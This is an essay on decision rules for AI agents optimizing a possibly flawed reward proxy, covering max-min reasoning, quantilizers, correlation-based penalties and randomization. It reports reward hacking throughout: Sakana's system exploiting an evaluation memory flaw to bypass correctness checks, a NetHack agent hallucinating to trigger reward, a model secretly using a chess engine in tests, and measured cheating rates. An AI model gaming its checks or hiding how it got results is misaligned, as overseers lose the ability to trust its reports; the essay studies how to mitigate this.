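# Ambiguity-averse alternatives to worst-case reasoning about misspecified rewards

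## The decision problem: a proxy with an unknown error

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose value depends less on unknown probabilities. Economists have studied it since the early 1960s, and the decision rules they built around it are also relevant to a problem in artificial intelligence. Designers give an agent a score to maximize. They know that the score differs somewhere from what they want, but nobody knows where or by how much. The score, or reward function, is the *proxy*. The *true objective* is what the designers want maximized, and the agent cannot observe it. An option's *hidden cost* is the amount by which the proxy overstates the option's true value.

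A cautious agent could assume the worst error consistent with what it knows and pick the policy with the best guaranteed result. This is the max-min rule, and whether the agent should follow it is less obvious. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, warn economists against considering only best guesses, which leaves out adverse possibilities, and against considering only bad outcomes, which can produce extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary conditions. Most alternatives to max-min are meant to fall between these two extremes.

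### A score and a task that came apart

Designers often have no choice but to use a proxy. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. Success may be too rare for a system to learn from, as in the dungeon game NetHack, where almost no agent ever wins, or the goal may be hard to state exactly, like a suitably polite tone of conversation. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways a proxy can go wrong: it can leave out some of what matters, include everything but weigh it wrongly, or measure something else entirely and rely on a correlation.

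In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The true objective was code that computes the right answer faster, and the proxy was an automatic evaluation that timed each kernel and checked its output. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus. In a statement printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana conceded that the search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized, hardened the evaluation and began revising its paper.

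A kernel that computes the wrong answer quickly scores well but has almost no value, so nearly all of its score is error. The decision problem is the one Sakana's engineers faced before they learned this, when they could suspect that the evaluation had a flaw but couldn't identify it.

A model can exploit an error in its proxy without any bad motive. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood or should have understood that intent. Motive still matters in one respect, because a decision rule for coping with a faulty proxy helps only if the agent follows it. A harder case is therefore what *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a reward-seeker, a model that has learned to target its grader's judgments.

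How often current systems game their scoring depends heavily on the system. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in tests the safety firm Gray Swan released in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating on cybersecurity tests, and pointed to training methods instead, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The low rates are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about loopholes that nobody has thought of than about those that testers thought to look for.

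### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

Suppose a bet pays 20 dollars if the player correctly predicts the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, so the bet is worth 10 dollars on average. This bet involves *risk*, which means that the outcome is unknown but the odds are known.

The second urn also holds 100 balls, red and black, in an undisclosed proportion. If it holds *r* red balls, a bet on red is worth 0.2*r* dollars on average, which is 8 dollars with 40 red balls, 12 dollars with 60, and 0 dollars with none. A player who does not trust any single probability distribution for *r* faces *ambiguity*.

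In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people prefer the first urn whether they bet on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. They imply a belief that red and black each have a chance below one half in that urn, but the two chances must add up to one.

Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion. Someone who would swap the first bet for a sure 9 dollars dislikes risk, but that choice doesn't show whether they also dislike ambiguity. If the same person would accept 8 dollars in place of the second bet, they are giving up the extra dollar because they don't know the odds.

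A strict follower of Leonard Savage, whose axioms lead to a single subjective probability for every event, would call the pattern a mistake. On this view, a player with no reason to favour either colour should set both chances to one half and value both bets alike. Theorists after Ellsberg proposed other axioms, under which the preference is coherent. Hansen and Sargent prefer the word "prudent" to "rational", since there are now several competing sets of axioms for rationality. The disagreement matters for proxies because an agent that fully trusts one probability distribution over the possible errors can average over them and maximize the result, so it needs no special rules for ambiguity.

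### Objectives as states, policies as acts

Economists describe a choice in terms of *states*, the ways the world might be, and *acts*, the things the chooser can do. Each act has a payoff in each state. For a faulty proxy, each state is a possible true objective, and each act is a policy, meaning a way of choosing among options, possibly with some randomness. A policy's payoff in a state is its value under that objective. The *error set* contains every possible true objective that the agent considers compatible with what it knows about the proxy.

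In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test concerned its ability to play chess, and gave it access to a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. But "your ability" fits at least two objectives, winning with any available tools or winning by unaided reasoning. In this decision problem, the two objectives are states, and using the engine and playing unaided are acts. Using the engine serves the first objective well but ruins the measurement under the second. Hoang then added a definition that left only the second reading, and Astra never used the engine in five further games, though that is a small sample.

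The word "state" has two senses here. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of proxy failure, which Neth's paper examines, a state is an arrangement of the world, and optimizing means changing it. For Savage, as Neth notes, a state is something the chooser is uncertain about and cannot change. Possible true objectives are states in Savage's sense, since no policy alters what the designers wanted.

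A reader may fairly object to treating objectives as states, because economic models usually take the utility function as known and the probabilities as unknown. In the urn, a win pays 20 dollars whatever the mix of balls. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) follows the same pattern, even though it studies a possibly misaligned AI that decides which patients to treat. The designer gains 1 from a treatment that works, loses 1 from one that does not, and gets 0 from withholding treatment. The designer knows these payoffs but is unsure whether the AI is aligned and how patients' attributes relate to the success of the treatment.

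When a proxy is faulty, the payoffs themselves are unknown. Treating each candidate payoff function as a state allows the economists' rules to be applied. Within each state, the value of every policy can be calculated, so only the weights on the states are missing. Hansen and Sargent permit this approach because their utility function may depend on the unknown parameter. They describe this dependence as arguably shorthand for a fuller model in which the parameter affects some later prize.

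With this shorthand, most rules can compare true values under different objectives only if those values are on one scale. The standard axioms behind the economists' rules also assume the same tastes in every state, so the formulas extend to possible objectives more easily than the arguments for them do. "Misspecification" in Hansen and Sargent's title means a flaw in a probability model, whereas a misspecified reward is a flaw in a payoff function.

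### Deterministic, truncated and randomized choice

A decision rule can recommend either a single plan or a probability for each plan. Given a hundred plans ranked by proxy score, an agent makes a *deterministic choice* if it takes the top plan with certainty, and a *randomized choice* if it assigns each plan a probability and draws one according to those probabilities.

*Truncated choice* limits which plans the agent can choose. Either the plans beyond some cut-off get zero probability, or the agent stops optimizing before it reaches the proxy's maximum. The choice can still be deterministic or randomized. For example, an agent that excludes the ten highest-scoring plans could take the eleventh or draw at random from the next twenty. The cut-off can also exclude low-scoring plans, as with a quantilizer, which draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the plans that some trusted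 way of acting would produce.

A toy example from Neth shows the appeal of stopping early. True value is the sum of two goods, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy counts only *x*. Suppose the agent starts with 3 of each, for a true value of 6. It can raise *x* to about 3.58 without reducing *y*, because some resources are unused, and true value rises to 6.58. After that, raising *x* further requires reducing *y*. At the proxy's maximum, *y* is zero, and *x* and true value are both about 4.25. An agent that stopped at the right moment would have kept the gain, but an agent that sees only the proxy has no sign of whether true value is rising or falling.

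Whether the rule is deterministic or randomized also matters to whoever must approve the system. A reviewer can inspect in advance the option that a deterministic rule will choose, but a randomized rule could choose any remaining option, including ones the reviewer would have refused.

### Four options and a limit on the error

Suppose an agent has four options, such as four ways of rewriting a program. They range from A, which engineers choose half the time, to D, an aggressive rewrite they seldom attempt. How often the engineers choose each option gives the *trusted distribution* γ, a known way of acting under which the designers believe the proxy is roughly right.

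| Option | Probability under γ | Proxy score | Hidden cost if all of it sits on this option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 1.33 |
| C | 15% | 6 | 2.67 |
| D | 5% | 10 | 8 |

"Roughly right" needs an exact meaning. Write *c* for the hidden cost of an option. It is never negative, and its average under γ is at most *k* = 0.4:

$$0.5\,c_A + 0.3\,c_B + 0.15\,c_C + 0.05\,c_D \le 0.4, \qquad c_A, c_B, c_C, c_D \ge 0$$

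The proxy score averages 2 under γ, so the designers are assuming that, across the engineers' usual choices, the proxy exaggerates by a fifth at most. A policy π that picks option *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the option's proxy score, has the true value

$$V(\pi, c) = \sum_i \pi_i\,(s_i - c_i)$$

A state is any set of four costs that satisfies the two conditions, and the error set contains all such states. One state has no hidden cost on any option. Another has a cost of 0.4 on every option, and a third has a cost of 2 on both C and D and none on the others. In the extreme states, all the hidden cost is on one option. An option's hidden cost can be at most *k* divided by its probability under γ, which for D is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8.

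So the assumption limits common options tightly and rare ones loosely. That seems to match how proxies fail. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent tasked with reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in the NetHack dungeon. It achieved an unprecedented 40 per cent success rate, mostly without leaving the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make nearby monsters change their appearance at random, and the reward function rewarded the agent once one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers guessed that a stronger search had reached rarer parts of the game. Checking a sample of ordinary behaviour would not reliably help either, because twenty independent draws from γ miss D about 36 per cent of the time.

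Assuming that the proxy never undervalues an option is a simplification, since real proxies sometimes do. But the limit depends on this assumption, because without it the proxy could understate A by 16 and overstate D by 168, and the average would still be 0.4.

A plain maximizer ignores the proxy's possible error and chooses D with probability 1, because D has the highest proxy score, 10. D's true value is 10 if the proxy is exact, 9.6 if the error is the same on every option, and only 2 if all of the error is on D.

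## The worst-case rule and what it recommends

If $\mathcal{E}$ is the error set, the max-min rule picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{E}}\ V(\pi,c)$$

In the four-option example, a plain maximizer takes D, which guarantees only 2. The max-min rule recommends a random draw between C and D, which guarantees 5. Slight changes in what the designers know about the error can change the recommendation to maximizing the proxy outright or ignoring it altogether.

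### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard foundation in 1989. Their chooser has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions over the states, instead of a single one, and values an act *f* at

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\int u(f)\,dP$$

where *u* is the utility of an outcome. In words, the chooser works out the act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure.

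The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences between acts satisfy certain conditions behaves as if they followed this formula. Most of the conditions are routine. The chooser can rank any two acts, the rankings are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and an act that does at least as well in every state ranks at least as high.

Two conditions matter most. Uncertainty aversion requires that if the chooser is indifferent between two acts, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Certainty-independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced, weakens an older axiom called independence. Independence requires a chooser who prefers *f* to *g* to also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to a mixture of *g* and *h* in the same proportions, whatever *h* is. Certainty-independence requires this only when *h* is worth the same in every state.

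Ellsberg's second urn shows why the max-min rule needs certainty-independence, a weaker axiom than full independence. Suppose the player knows that the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and cares only about average winnings. A bet on red guarantees 8 dollars on average, so a max-min player prefers a sure 9 dollars. Now mix each option half and half with a bet on black. The red bet becomes a coin toss between red and black, worth 10 dollars whatever the urn holds. The sure 9 dollars becomes a coin toss between 9 dollars and a bet that may be worth only 8, so it guarantees 8.50. The player now prefers the mixture with red. Certainty-independence allows this reversal, which full independence forbids, because the value of a bet on black varies with the urn and offsets the weakness of a bet on red. The same effect explains why a coin toss can help when the proxy is faulty.

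An error set contains states, whereas $\mathcal{P}$ contains distributions over states, but the two formulas agree if $\mathcal{P}$ includes every distribution over the error set, because the lowest average then equals the lowest single value. A more serious difference is that the theorem derives the set of distributions from the chooser's preferences. The axioms don't specify which set to have, so a coherent max-min chooser can still have a bad one. Designers have to build the error set from what they know about the proxy.

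### From an average error to a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, an agent that draws from the top tenth of γ incurs at most ten times γ's expected cost, and one that draws from the top hundredth incurs at most a hundred times.

The max-min version takes only a few lines. Write γ*ᵢ* for the probability of option *i* under the trusted distribution. The hidden cost that a policy can expect to pay is

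$$\sum_i \pi_i c_i=\sum_i \frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}\,\gamma_i c_i\ \le\ \max_i\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}\ \sum_i\gamma_i c_i\ \le\ k\,\max_i\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The first inequality uses the assumption that no cost is negative, and the second uses the limit *k* on the average. Both become equalities when the whole error sits on the option with the largest ratio π*ᵢ*/γ*ᵢ*. So the guaranteed value is exactly

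$$\min_{c}V(\pi,c)=\sum_i\pi_i s_i-k\,\max_i\frac{\pi_i}{\gamma_i}$$

Only two features of a policy matter here: its average proxy score, and how much it overuses its most overused option. Suppose the agent caps that overuse at some multiple *t*. The best it can then do is give the top-scoring option *t* times its usual probability, do the same for the next, and carry on until the probability runs out. That is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*, so the only remaining question is which *q* to use. In the example, the guaranteed value changes along straight lines as *t* grows, so the best choice must be at one of four points:

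| *q* | Policy | Average proxy score | Largest expected cost, *k*/*q* | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as γ | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | B 60%, C 30%, D 10% | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | C 75%, D 25% | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | D 100% | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The best single option is C, which guarantees 6 − 2.67 = 3.33. An agent that must commit to one option therefore gives up a third of the guarantee.

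No policy can guarantee more than 5, because the error set contains an objective under which the agent can earn at most 5. This objective has a hidden cost of 5 on D, 1 on C and nothing on A or B. Its average cost under γ is 0.05 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.4, so it belongs to the error set. Under it, C and D are each worth 5, B is worth 2 and A is worth 0.

This objective also shows where the cut-off comes from. It trims every score above 5 down to 5 and leaves the rest alone. In general, the guaranteed value *W* is the number that solves

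$$\sum_i \gamma_i\,\max(s_i-W,\,0)=k$$

and the rule admits exactly the options whose proxy score exceeds *W*. The reason is simple arithmetic. If the agent draws from a set of top options in proportion to γ, its guarantee is the sum of γ*ᵢsᵢ* over the set, minus *k*, divided by the set's total probability. Adding one more option averages its score into that figure, so the guarantee rises only if the score is higher than the guarantee already is. B scores 2, and adding it would drag the guarantee from 5 down to 3.2.

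The designers don't need to know *k* precisely, because the 75/25 mixture stays optimal for any *k* between 0.2 and 1, although its guarantee falls from 6 to 2 across that range. Below 0.2 the rule always chooses D, between 1 and 2 it gives B some probability, and above 2 it imitates γ.

The essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* offers one way to find *k*, using a tool from machine learning. Designers can compare the proxy with the true value on fresh examples of ordinary behaviour, then use statistical theory to derive an upper limit on the average error. The essay's own limit concerns how much probability a learned model assigned to the true values. With that kind of limit, the best policy is sometimes not a quantilizer, and it can exclude the highest-scoring options if their estimates are too noisy.

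### When the designers know something else about the error

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that the proxy never understates an option. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, keeps the limit on the average error and varies the range of errors possible on each option. Applied to the example, with the limit of 0.4 in force throughout, the results are:

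| Possible error on each option | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement only | C 75%, D 25% | 5 |
| Overstatement, or understatement by at most 1 | B 60%, C 30%, D 10% | 2.2 |
| Overstatement or understatement of any size | Same as γ | 1.6 |
| Overstatement by at most 4, understatement of any size | D 100% | 6 |

An understated option is better than it looks, but its error can offset an overstatement elsewhere in the average. In the earlier case, A is understated by 16 and D is overstated by 168. The 75/25 mixture never picks A and picks D a quarter of the time, so its true value is 7 − 42 = −35. Larger offsetting errors lower that value without limit. Only imitating γ is safe, because an agent that picks each option as often as γ does loses exactly the average error, which the designers have limited.

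Between these extremes, Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to a proxy that can understate any option by at most *b*. The guarantee becomes

$$\sum_i\pi_i s_i-\frac{k}{q}-\Big(\frac1q-1\Big)b$$

In the example, the 75/25 mixture remains the best choice up to *b* = 0.6. Beyond *b* = 1.6, imitation takes over.

Designers therefore have to be careful about which average they have limited. If *k* limits the average *size* of the error, understatements count as errors too and can no longer cancel out overstatements, so the quantilizer is optimal again. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that a limit on the average distance between proxy and true utility always leads to a quantilizer. An agent has no guarantee if it treats "the proxy is right on average" as if it meant "the proxy is off by 0.4 on average", which is a far stronger claim.

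By contrast, a designer who can cap the loss from any single option may do better by letting the agent maximize the proxy. Carey proves that if the proxy overstates no option by more than *m* but may understate by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. Here D guarantees 10 − *m* and imitation guarantees 1.6, so the agent should maximize whenever *m* is below 8.4. If the proxy also never understates, the 75/25 mixture again guarantees 5, so the agent should choose D only when *m* is below 5.

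The average under γ places no limit on the error of options that γ never produces, so a policy that gives any of them positive probability has no guarantee. Carey points out that when the options form a continuum, each option has probability zero under γ, so no deterministic choice has a guarantee. This includes choices made by the common method of maximizing a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations.

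Carey also ran experiments on three control tasks with altered rewards. In the first, a car was meant to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than those agents on the true objective. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

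Pinball was the only task where the theorem's assumption held, so the theory predicted success on the wrong task. Carey mentions two likely sources of extra error: the agents saw only a sample of demonstrations, and they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes. These are small networks from 2019, so I would not read much into the exact ranking, but the gap between an ideal quantilizer and a trained one is a general problem.

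### Knowing a correlation instead of an average

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start from a different piece of knowledge. They suppose that the designers know the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true objective across the behaviour of a reference policy, which plays the part of γ. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from γ. For a single choice among options, it maximizes

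$$\sum_i\pi_i s_i-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_i\frac{\pi_i^2}{\gamma_i}-1$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under γ. The quantity χ² is zero when the agent imitates γ and grows quickly as the agent favours rare options. In tasks with many steps, the method compares how often each policy takes each action in each situation.

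ORPO comes with a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, but it does not solve the worst-case problem itself. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do solve it. Rescale the proxy so that under γ it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the result *z*. On the same scale, every objective with correlation *r* has the form

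$$r\,z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;w$$

where *w* is any pattern of values with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with *z* under γ. The designers know nothing else about *w*. Let *a* be the policy's average of *z*. The ratio π/γ then splits into a part that follows the proxy in a straight line, 1 + *az*, and a remainder of size √(χ² − *a*²). The worst *w* points directly against that remainder, so the guaranteed value is

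$$r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)-a^2}$$

ORPO penalizes every departure from γ, while this formula penalizes only the part that the proxy doesn't account for. If the ratio π/γ increases linearly with the proxy score, the penalty is zero. The agent can therefore shift probability toward higher-scoring options in this way without penalty until the lowest-scoring option reaches zero probability. In the example, this happens when each ratio equals half the proxy score: 0 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and 5 for D. Multiplying by γ gives probabilities of 30 per cent for B, 45 per cent for C and 25 per cent for D.

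This mixture is optimal for every positive correlation up to about 0.73. Beyond that, the ratio is still a straight line cut off at zero, but the line is steeper and the cut-off is higher. At *r* = 0.9 the rule recommends 54 per cent C and 46 per cent D, and above about 0.96 it recommends only D. At low correlations, ORPO's formula puts more weight on D than the rule does, with 31 per cent at *r* = 0.5.

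The two error sets are poor substitutes for each other because they rank the quantilizer and the 30/45/25 mixture in opposite orders. Under the limit on average hidden cost, the quantilizer guarantees 5 and the mixture guarantees 3.8. Under a correlation of 0.5, the quantilizer guarantees an improvement over γ of 0.18 standard deviations of the true objective, compared with 0.69 for the mixture. A designer has to decide which fact about the proxy is known before choosing an error set.

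### How correlation-based training performed

Liu and colleagues trained agents on the proxy alone in five simulated environments. The table shows the results on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. "Worst case" means the value under the least favourable objective that has the assumed correlation, excluding behaviour the reference policy never showed.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
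|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Rewards speed in place of short commutes | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits political cost | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | Counts the patient's costs, not health risk | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | Gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
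| Chatbot training | Uses a small model to judge answers | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The chatbot test used a judge with 8 billion parameters to represent the true objective and one with 70 million to produce the proxy.

Max-min training had the highest worst-case reward, the quantity it optimizes, in all five environments. ORPO scored highest on the true reward in three of them. A fairer test of robustness sampled 1,000 possible objectives at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. In that test, the max-min agents had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations.

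Training evidently failed to find a true max-min policy, since the last column contains negative numbers. An agent that copied the reference policy exactly would score 0 under every objective in the error set, so a true max-min policy could never have a guarantee below 0. Part of the difficulty is probably that the method has to estimate the ratio π/γ, which it does with a separate neural network in the more complex environments. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly for ORPO, ORPO's worst case improved too.

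The choice of *r* is a further weakness. Liu and colleagues did not know the correlation, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The traffic results were very sensitive to this choice. On the original scale, the reference policy scored −1,004, and max-min training beat it at only two of the nine values of *r*, 0.3 and 0.4. ORPO beat it at seven of nine, though the corresponding settings of its penalty covered a much narrower range. For practical use, Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, computing a confidence interval for the correlation, and setting *r* to the lower end.

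A second version of the method addresses the worry that the error set is too broad by assuming that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. This rules out many bizarre objectives. When the test allowed only such sums, the worst case in traffic was 0.20. It fell to −0.12 when the test used the true reward's features, one of which the agent had not seen in training.

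### Stopping early under an angle bound

An earlier version of the idea needs no trusted distribution. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each reward function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every pairing of a situation and an action. They assume that the arrows of the proxy and the true objective differ by at most an angle θ. As the agent optimizes the proxy, it first moves straight along the proxy's arrow. Eventually the probability of some action reaches zero, the path bends, and each further unit of movement brings a smaller gain in proxy reward. The agent should stop once that gain falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow, because going further would reduce the reward under at least one objective within the angle.

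In the four-option example, the path starts from equal probabilities and reduces the probability of A to zero first, then B, then C. With a bound of 30 degrees, the agent stops when B reaches zero, leaving C at 33 per cent and D at 67 per cent. With a bound of 50 degrees, it stops when A reaches zero, leaving B at 11 per cent, C at 33 per cent and D at 56 per cent. These policies choose D much more often than the quantilizer does, because the angle treats all four options alike, however rarely engineers choose them. Under the limit on average hidden cost, the 33/67 mixture guarantees 3.33, no more than C alone.

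A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the two approaches are closely related. Karwowski and colleagues also derive the best policy overall, not just the best stopping point on one path. This policy maximizes the part of the agent's behaviour along the proxy, minus tan θ times the part perpendicular to it. Dividing the 2026 formula by *r* gives the same expression, except that the 2026 formula weights every option by γ and measures departures from γ.

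Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. Across 30,400 data points, optimising the proxy harder eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 per cent of cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it reduced the agents' reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The protection also depends on θ being at least as large as the true angle. If θ is smaller, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops.

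### The edge of the error set

The usual complaint about all these rules is that the most extreme objectives in the error set determine the answer, however implausible they are. In the example, the 75/25 mixture beats D only if D's hidden cost exceeds C's by more than 4. That requires at least half of all the error the limit allows to fall on D, which engineers choose one time in twenty. If the error is the same on every option, the mixture earns 6.6 and D earns 9.6. Someone who thinks concentrated error unlikely will find three points a lot to give up for protection against it, but the max-min rule ignores how likely each objective in the error set is. New data therefore change its recommendation only if they exclude some objective. Softer rules penalize implausible errors.

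A single far-fetched possibility can also change the recommendation. If the designers admit that the proxy might understate options without limit, even if they consider this wildly improbable, the rule recommends plain imitation instead of the 75/25 mixture. The label "worst-case optimal" doesn't help to choose between rules either. In a comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a reader observes that almost every sensible penalty on an agent's behaviour is optimal for some worst-case problem. The essay concedes that strong caution limits what an agent can do and so tempts its developers to bypass it.

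Defenders of max-min can reply that the rule needs no probabilities, and that nobody has good ones for this problem. Critics who call concentrated error implausible must estimate how implausible it is, though nobody has identified the flaw. A low estimate is also suspect because D attracts the agent with its high score, and an undeserved bonus can make a score high, so a search for top scores tends to find the errors. The guarantee of 5 holds whatever the odds are, provided that the limit of 0.4 is correct and the proxy never understates an option's value.

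## When randomizing helps

In the four-option example, a random draw between C and D guarantees 5, while C alone guarantees only 3.33, even though randomizing provides no information about where a proxy goes wrong. The gain comes from a hedge that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in 1961, in reply to Ellsberg.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa argued that people who prefer the first of Ellsberg's urns could instead toss a fair coin and bet on the second urn, choosing red if the coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whichever colour the ball is, they have an even chance of winning, the same as with the first urn. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, presents this as a criticism of ambiguity-averse preferences, because the player can get rid of the unknown odds by tossing a coin.

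The draw between C and D does the same for the proxy's error:

| Where the hidden cost sits | Value of C | Value of D | Value of the 75/25 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on C | 3.33 | 10 | 5 |
| All on D | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 on C and 5 on D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The weights have to be 75 and 25 because engineers choose C three times as often as D. With the same ratio in the mixture, its value is

$$7-5\,(0.15\,c_C+0.05\,c_D)$$

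and the bracket is the part of the average error that C and D use up, which is at most 0.4. How the error divides between the two no longer matters. With any other ratio it would matter, and the worst division would bring the guarantee below 5.

The hedge fails if the error can depend on the result of the draw. Someone who fills the urn after seeing the coin land can make every bet lose. In the example, a hidden cost that always landed on the selected option would reduce C to 3.33 and D to 2, and the mixture would be worth 0.75 × 3.33 + 0.25 × 2 = 3. The hedge still works if only the probabilities are known. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, mention a similar result from game theory, used in planning security patrols: the side that moves first can gain by randomizing if its opponent sees the probabilities but not the decision.

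### Two ways to value a mixture

The values 5 and 3 come from doing the same two operations in a different order. The agent gets 5 by averaging over the coin flip within each state and then taking the lowest average. It gets 3 by first finding each option's worst-case value and then averaging those values. Under the second method, a mixture can never score higher than the best option in it, so flipping the coin doesn't help and the agent should choose C.

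Saito's model allows both. Applied to hidden costs, its formula is

$$\delta\,\min_{c}\sum_i\pi_i(s_i-c_i)\;+\;(1-\delta)\sum_i\pi_i\,\min_{c}(s_i-c_i)$$

An agent with δ = 1 fully accepts Raiffa's argument, one with δ = 0 sees no benefit in randomizing, and one with a negative δ dislikes randomizing. In the example, the 75/25 mixture is worth 3 + 2δ, and C is worth 3.33 whatever δ is. Of all policies, the mixture is therefore best if δ is above one sixth, and C is best if δ is below it.

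Saito defends the second method by arguing that a coin tossed before the state is known protects the player only until it lands. After heads, the player holds an ordinary bet on red, with all its ambiguity. Similarly, the agent's guarantee of 5 applies to the average over the draw, and once the agent has drawn D, it can count on only 2.

### Whether the error is already in place

Theorists describe whatever determines the state as a move by "nature". Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, split that move in two. Nature chooses a set of probability distributions, called a scenario, before the agent acts. After the agent acts, nature chooses one distribution from that set. Randomizing protects against the first choice but not the second, so it may remove only part of the ambiguity.

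Suppose half the error allowed by the limit is already in place and the other half can still land on whichever option the agent draws. The mixture's average score is 7. The half already in place lowers this by at most 1, and the other half lowers it by 2 on average, so the mixture guarantees 4. More generally, if a share φ of the error is in place before the draw, the mixture guarantees 3 + 2φ. This is Saito's formula with φ in place of δ, so δ can be read as the share of error already in place, which designers can investigate. Randomizing helps if more than a sixth of the possible error is already in place.

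A true objective that is fixed but unknown corresponds to φ = 1. The flaw in Sakana's evaluation code existed before the search began, so no random draw could have changed where it was. Raiffa's argument applies in full to a proxy of this kind, and the mixture's guaranteed average is 5.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, model the case where the coin resolves before the urn. A bet that depends on both is then just as ambiguous as a plain bet on red. They consider either order equally plausible in general and leave the choice to the application. The table above doesn't depend on the order, because it requires only that the hidden costs be the same whichever option the agent draws. An agent usually sees its draw long before anyone discovers the flaw in its proxy, but that order alone is no reason to adopt their model. A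 designer can still choose to judge a plan by how it looks after the draw, but that choice reflects a preference about risk and regret and doesn't follow from the timing.

In some cases the costs do respond to what the agent does. In the chess test described earlier, "your ability" could mean playing with or without an engine. If evaluators chose a meaning only after seeing what the agent did, and tended to choose the one it had violated, randomizing would give little protection. A similar problem arises when an attacker can see which program a company has deployed and then looks for weaknesses in it.

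The options in a random draw need to be finished plans. Suppose that "D" is a family of aggressive rewrites, and that an agent that draws D then searches the family for the highest proxy score. The search may find a rewrite with an error that the typical member of the family lacks. The hidden harm from D then depends on what the agent does after the draw, so the limit that designers measured on engineers' own rewrites no longer applies.

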